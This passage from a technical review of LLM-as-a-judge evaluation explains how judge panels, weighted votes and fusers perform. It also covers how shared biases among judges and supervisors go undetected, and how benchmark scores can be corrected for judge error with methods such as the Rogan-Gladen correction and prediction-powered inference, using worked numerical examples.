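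Comparison with human labels supports the same caution on a task closer to judging. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models classified the difficulties that students showed in 100 excerpts from maths tutoring. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.76 to 0.78 with one another and 0.52 to 0.60 with the human consensus. Their majority label's agreement with the human consensus was 0.57, lower than the best single model's.

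Letting models confer before they vote can make their agreement useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) studies systems in which models answer medical questions in rounds and stop once they agree. Since nearly every run ends in agreement, the final level of agreement separated right from wrong answers no better than chance, with a discrimination of 0.50 to 0.51. Agreement in the first round did better, at 0.64 to 0.70, so developers who use such systems have reason to keep the first votes. Answers were wrong 13.4% of the time when the models agreed in the first round and 58.2% of the time when agreement took until the fourth.

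### Weighted votes and fusers

A simple majority vote, which gives every judge equal weight, can do worse than the best judge. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time and the best model 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the votes did not show which one.

Confidence-weighted voting adds up the judges' confidence in each answer, so two judges at 90% outvote three at 55%, by 1.80 to 1.65. The method depends on judges being more confident in correct verdicts than in wrong ones, but most judges' stated confidence hardly differs between the two.

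LLM-as-a-Fuser, which Tian and colleagues proposed alongside their 2025 tests of overconfidence, uses one model, the fuser, to combine the judgments. The fuser reads the question, both answers, and every judge's explanation as well as its verdict and confidence, then gives its own verdict and confidence. The table shows results on JudgeBench, with ECE in percentage points.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE |
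|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 80.0% | 10.8 |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 80.0% | 10.4 |
| Vote weighted by confidence and inverse entropy | 81.7% | 8.5 |
| Fuser: Qwen3-235B | 86.3% | 6.4 |
| Fuser: o3-mini | 84.9% | 8.2 |
| Fuser: DeepSeek-R1 | 68.6% | 21.4 |
| Fuser: GPT-4o | 49.7% | 44.1 |
| Qwen3-235B alone, stated confidence | 77.4% | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 alone, ten samples | 85.4% | 7.2 |

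The results depend heavily on which model is the fuser. Qwen3-235B overturned the majority correctly on 34 pairs and wrongly on 12, while GPT-4o did so correctly on 6 and wrongly on 112. DeepSeek-R1 did worse as a fuser than as a single judge.

The gain also shrinks against a stronger baseline. Tian and colleagues report a gain of almost nine points for their best fuser over the same model's stated confidence. But that fuser, the best of twelve they tried, was right on only three more of the 350 pairs than a majority vote of ten samples from DeepSeek-R1 alone. Choosing the best fuser on the test data also inflates its measured accuracy.

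*Who can we trust?* (2026) estimates how far to trust each judge without human labels. Its method, BT-σ, extends the Bradley-Terry model by fitting one quality score per text and one reliability parameter per judge to all the judges' pairwise probabilities. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can fit its preferences, so such contradictions lower its estimated reliability. The paper reports that BT-σ ranks texts better than plain averaging and better than temperature scaling fitted on human labels, and that its reliability estimates closely follow a separate measure of how rarely each judge contradicts itself in this way.

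The method can discount a noisy judge, but it cannot detect a bias that most of the panel shares, because it measures consistency rather than accuracy. If two of three judges always prefer the longer text, their preferences fit a single ranking perfectly. A third judge that checks for factual errors but occasionally contradicts itself would then appear to be the unreliable one.

### Fourteen judges of program feedback

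In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) tested panels on a task where the judges shared a strong bias towards accepting. Language models wrote feedback on 366 incorrect Python programs by school students, and 14 models judged whether each comment was valid. Human experts labelled the comments from six of the models that wrote feedback. The judges typically accepted over 96% of the valid comments but rejected less than 25% of the invalid ones. Because only about 7.5% of comments were invalid, a judge that accepted everything would have looked accurate.

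The study used 14 judges to estimate the share of valid comments from each writer. The worst single judge was off by up to 17.6 percentage points, and a majority vote by up to 14.8. Much of the majority vote's error came from missing or unusable verdicts, and repairing most of them reduced its maximum error to 4.8 points. A minority veto, which rejects a comment if at least four judges call it invalid, reduced the maximum error to 2.8 points.

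The veto's small error comes partly from mistakes that cancel. It accepted 95.5% of valid comments and rejected 30.9% of invalid ones. With 7.5% of comments invalid, it wrongly accepts 5.2 comments per hundred and wrongly rejects 4.2, so its estimate of the share of valid comments is off by one point, although it misjudges more than nine in total. Only about 36% of the comments it rejects are invalid. The rule is suited to estimating a writer's average quality, but would be a poor filter for individual comments. It also needs human labels, which Jain and colleagues used to choose the threshold of four.

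The 14 judges unanimously accepted more than a quarter of the invalid comments, so no vote among them could have caught those comments. If the judges had erred independently and each had missed 75% of the invalid comments, all 14 would have missed the same comment only 1.8% of the time.

Jain and colleagues' second method models the bias directly. If a writer's true share of valid comments is g, and a judge accepts a fraction v⁺ of valid comments and rejects a fraction v⁻ of invalid ones, the judge should accept a share

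P = g·v⁺ + (1 − g)(1 − v⁻).

A regression finds the values of g, v⁺ and v⁻ that best reproduce all the judges' acceptance rates, with a penalty for departing from the values known from human labels. Its maximum error was 15.8 points without labels. Labels for one writer's comments reduced this to the same level as the veto's maximum error, and labels for five writers' comments reduced it to 1.2 points.

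That last figure looks better than it should beside the veto's 2.8. The regression was fitted on five of the six labelled writers and tested on the one left out, so its "maximum" is the error on a single writer, averaged over the six ways of leaving one out, while the veto's figure is the largest of six errors. The regression also assumes that a judge's error rates are the same for every writer. The findings of Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues make this doubtful when judge and writer are similar models.

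### When the supervisor shares the mistake

The same problem arises when one model supervises another. Suppose both models are wrong on 10% of four-option questions, and the supervisor approves any answer that matches its own. If their errors are independent, the supervisor approves 3.3% of the other model's mistakes, because it has a 10% chance of being wrong and then a one-in-three chance of picking the same wrong option. If it is wrong on half of the questions the other model gets wrong, and picks the same wrong option in 60% of those cases, it approves 30% of the mistakes. It may approve them with high confidence, and a second supervisor that makes the same errors would approve them too.

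Goel and colleagues worry that developers will rely more on AI supervisors as mistakes become harder for people to find, while models' mistakes become more alike. Choosing a supervisor from another company is a reasonable precaution but doesn't establish that its mistakes are independent. A developer has to measure how much the models' mistakes overlap, using questions from the same task with known answers.

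Human checks should include cases on which all the models agree. People are usually sent only the disagreements, to save their time, so they never see a mistake that the whole panel makes. They can estimate how common such mistakes are by checking a random sample of unanimous approvals. If they check 45 and find no errors, the binomial test puts the error rate among unanimous approvals below 5% with 90% confidence. If the sample contains even one error, the test no longer supports that limit, and the developer needs either more labels or more human review.

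## Whether benchmark scores can be corrected for judge error

A judge's two kinds of error can cancel out in a benchmark score, as they nearly did under the minority veto on program feedback. How much they cancel depends on how good the tested model is.

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers (its sensitivity) and rejects 70% of wrong ones (its specificity). If a share θ of a model's answers are right, the judge accepts a share p = 0.9θ + 0.3(1 − θ) of all the answers.

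| True accuracy | Benchmark score |
|---|---|
| 30% | 48% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 70% | 72% |
| 90% | 84% |

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones, whichever model wrote them. A true gap of 20 points between two models then appears as a gap of about 12. Scores are too high for models whose true accuracy is below 75% and too low for models above it, and a larger test set doesn't remove this bias.

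### Undoing the judge's errors

Solving the general version of that equation for θ gives

true accuracy = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Applied to a benchmark, it subtracts the rate at which the judge accepts wrong answers from the score, then divides by Youden's J, the difference between the rates at which the judge accepts right and wrong answers. If those rates are 0.9 and 0.3, J is 0.6, and the correction turns a score of 72% into an accuracy of 70% and a score of 60% into 50%. If J is zero, the score provides no information about accuracy.

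A judge with low sensitivity can also miss a problem completely. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge of transaction agents that caught about a fifth of the known failure patterns. If such a judge reports no failures, the formula gives a failure rate of zero, even if failures of the kinds the judge misses are common.

Developers have to estimate sensitivity and specificity from answers that people have also marked, which adds uncertainty. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, build a confidence interval that includes it. If the judge marks n test answers, and the calibration set has m₁ right answers and m₀ wrong ones, the variance of the corrected score is approximately

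[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²,

where q₁ is the sensitivity and q₀ the specificity. The first term comes from the test set and the other two from the calibration set. With 1,000 test answers, 100 calibration answers of each kind and a true accuracy of 70%, the 95% interval is 70% ± 9.4 points. Marking unlimited test answers would only narrow it to ± 8.2. The final version of the interval also includes a small adjustment for small samples.

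The usual confidence interval around the raw score ignores the judge's errors. For the model that is right 50% of the time, that interval is 60% ± 3 points, which excludes the true accuracy. In simulations with the same judge, Lee and colleagues found that their interval contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time, while the raw interval almost never did, except at a few accuracies where the judge's errors nearly cancelled out.

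### When error rates differ between models

The correction assumes that the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on the calibration answers as on the tested model's answers, but the share of correct answers may differ. A developer can therefore label one calibration set and use it for every model on a benchmark, which is the method's main advantage. If ten models share 200 labels, each can have an interval of about ±9 points. Dividing the 200 labels among the ten models' own answers would leave 20 for each and give intervals of about ±20 points.

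Correcting several models' scores with the same error rates assumes that the judge is equally accurate on all of them. This assumption can fail if a stronger model makes subtler mistakes or if the judge is lenient towards models like itself. Suppose two models are both right 70% of the time. The judge accepts 90% of each model's right answers, but rejects 70% of the first model's wrong answers and only 50% of the second's. The raw scores are 72% and 78%. Correcting both with the first model's error rates gives 70% and 80%, which widens a false gap from 6 points to 10.

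A shared correction also can't fix a wrong ranking. As long as J is positive, the correction applies the same increasing function to every score, so it widens the gaps between models without changing their order. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that a judge can reverse the order of models more accurate than itself when its own answers serve as the key. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly. One model gets those 80 and 5 more right, and another gets those 80 and 15 more. Their true accuracies are 85% and 95%, but the judge scores them at 95% and 85% because it marks a model's answer as correct whenever both make the same mistake.

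If error rates differ for an observable reason, such as answer length, Lee and colleagues suggest estimating them separately for short and long answers, correcting each group's score and then averaging the results. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also lets error rates vary between groups, within a maximum-likelihood fit.

### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, take another approach, which needs no estimate of sensitivity or specificity:

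estimate = judge's average on unlabelled answers + average of (human label − judge's verdict) on labelled answers.

Suppose the judge accepts 72% of a model's 1,000 unlabelled answers. On 200 other answers from the same model, the judge accepts 146 and people accept 142. People's acceptance rate is 2 points lower, so the corrected estimate is 70%.

Prediction-powered inference makes no assumption about the judge, but the labelled answers must be a random sample of the tested model's answers. If they came from the model that is right 50% of the time, the judge would overrate them by 10 points, and the estimate for the better model would be 62%. The sensitivity and specificity correction would still give 70%. Prediction-powered inference does correct the score of the model whose wrong answers are harder to spot, because that model's own labelled answers show that the judge overrates it by 8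 points.

The labels must also not have been used to develop the judge. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that confidence intervals are too narrow if the same data were used to train the predicting model. Using the labels to improve a judge's prompt would probably cause a similar problem.

With a poor judge, the prediction-powered estimate can be less precise than the average of the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) therefore gives weight λ to the prediction-powered estimate and 1 − λ to the human average, choosing λ to minimise the variance. The table shows the 95% margins of error for the example judge and a model that is right 70% of the time, with 200 labelled answers and 1,000 unlabelled ones.

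| Method | Margin (points) |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ± 6.4 |
| Sensitivity and specificity correction | ± 9.4 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ± 6.2 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | ± 5.3 |

In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that this order of the three corrections holds for any imperfect judge that is better than chance, if the samples are large and the labelled answers are drawn at random from the test. The sensitivity and specificity correction does worst because it uses the labels only to estimate the judge's error rates and ignores their direct evidence about the model's accuracy. A maximum-likelihood fit that uses both kinds of information is as precise as the tuned method.

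Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, using 10% of them as labels. The 90% intervals for Claude Opus 4's win rate against three other models were 27 to 30 points wide with the tuned method and 76 to 96 points wide with the sensitivity and specificity correction. But the labels alone, 41 to 49 votes per pair, would give intervals about 23 to 26 points wide by the standard formula. The two judges, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2, had a J between 0.14 and 0.46, too low for their verdicts to add much to the labels.

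### A comparison that comes out backwards

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on the biology questions of MMLU-Pro. Gemma was ahead by 4.8 points according to the answer key. With Mistral Large as the judge, the methods gave these estimates of Gemma's lead:

| Method | Estimated lead (points) | 95% interval |
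|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Error rates shared by both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Error rates for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's. Dividing the raw gap by 0.38 gives a corrected gap of −33, so the shared correction almost tripled a gap that already had the wrong sign. Estimating error rates separately for each model removed the false confidence, but dividing by Gemma's J, which was near zero, made the interval too wide to be useful.

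Tuned prediction-powered inference correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead, and the interval excluded the true value. The labelled questions probably happened to favour Gemma more than the test questions did. That would also explain why the estimate with a second judge, Gemma 4 31B, was similar at +13.7, since both estimates used the same labels.

On mathematics questions, where the models were almost tied, the shared correction gave Qwen a lead of 8.9 points with Mistral Large as the judge. The interval for that lead excluded zero, even though a check had found no clear difference in J between the models. Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity, specificity and J for each model, with intervals, before relying on a shared correction. This requires labels for each model, so a shared correction saves much less labeling until the developer has shown that the judge's error rates are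 similar across models.

### How many labels a judge can save

Dorner and colleagues ask how much any unbiased correction can gain from a judge. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's yes/no verdicts and the true labels, each human label can be worth at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels used alone, however many answers the judge marks. For the example judge and the model that is right 70% of the time, ρ² is 0.375, so 200 labels can be worth at most 320.

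They then prove that ρ² is at most 0.5 if the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time but no more often than the tested model's answers. In that case, a judge can at most halve the number of human labels needed. For example, suppose a model is right on 90 of 100 answers and the judge misjudges 10. In the best case for the correction, the judge rejects all 10 wrong answers and 10 right ones. A rejected answer then has only a 50% chance of being wrong, so people still have to mark many of them. Here ρ² is 0.44, and each human label is worth 1.8 labels without the judge.

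High agreement with people doesn't guarantee that a judge saves any labels. Like the proof auditors that accept nearly everything, a judge that accepted a random 90% of this model's answers would usually agree with people but save none.

The limit depends on several conditions:

- The judge is no better at marking than the model is at the task. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from 2 to 4. Checking against a reference solution can be much easier than solving the problem, so a grader may save more.
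- People label a random sample of the answers. Dorner and colleagues state in a later revision that the result doesn't cover adaptive choices of what to label.
- The correction treats all questions alike and doesn't model which ones are hard.

In tests on MMLU and MT-Bench, the calculated limit stayed below 2 except when strong models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The judges tested date from 2024 or earlier. Stronger judges would save more when evaluating a fixed set of older models, but the newest models are harder to judge.

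The sensitivity and specificity correction has a stricter requirement, because it can do worse than using the labels alone. Lee and colleagues calculate when it does better than using the same labels to score the model directly. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least 85%, even in the most favourable case, where the model being scored is right half the time. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, including Claude Opus 4.6, met this condition, though GPT-4.1 mini did on AlpacaEval, which is easier. Each Arena vote comes from a single user, so disagreement between people may keep even an excellent judge below 85%. The calculation also covers only one model, and sharing the labels among several would favour the correction.

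### What calibrated confidence adds

Neither correction needs a calibrated judge to give an unbiased average, but calibration can make the estimate more precise. Chen and colleagues show that the most efficient estimator replaces each verdict with the chance that people would accept the answer, given that verdict. In the example, that chance is 87.5% for answers the judge accepts and 25% for those it rejects. With yes/no verdicts, the tuned version of prediction-powered inference is already as precise, so recalibrating the verdicts does not improve the estimate's precision.

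Confidence scores add information if they separate good verdicts from bad ones. Suppose the example judge also reports high or low confidence:

| Verdict | Confidence | Answers | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | High | 48 | 46 |
| Accept | Low | 24 | 17 |
| Reject | Low | 10 | 5 |
| Reject | High | 18 | 2 |

With many unlabelled answers, 200 labels now give the precision of about 380 instead of 320. Overstating every probability by 10 points would change nothing, because the error appears in both the labelled and unlabelled averages and cancels. Doubling the gaps between the probabilities would also change nothing, because λ would halve. Only distortions that can't be undone by shifting and rescaling the probabilities reduce precision.

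Dorner and colleagues tested correcting benchmark scores on MMLU with Llama 3.1 405B as the judge. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes/no verdicts always reduced the number of labels needed, but by less than a factor of two when the evaluated model was about as strong as the judge or stronger.

The judge's confidence can also guide which answers people label. In the table, labelling more of the low-confidence answers, and weighting the results to compensate, would make 200 labels as informative as about 430. Dropping the low-confidence verdicts from the benchmark could bias the score, because the judge may be unsure more often about one model's answers than another's.

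The average of a perfectly calibrated judge's probabilities would equal the model's accuracy, so measuring accuracy would require no labels. But the right probabilities depend on the share of answers that are correct, just as a safety classifier's depend on the share of messages that are harmful. A judge calibrated on the model that is right 50% of the time would estimate the better model's accuracy at 57.5%, when it is actually 70%.

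Correcting a benchmark's average score for judge error doesn't show which verdicts are wrong, so a developer who wants a person to review the doubtful ones still needs a confidence score for each verdict.
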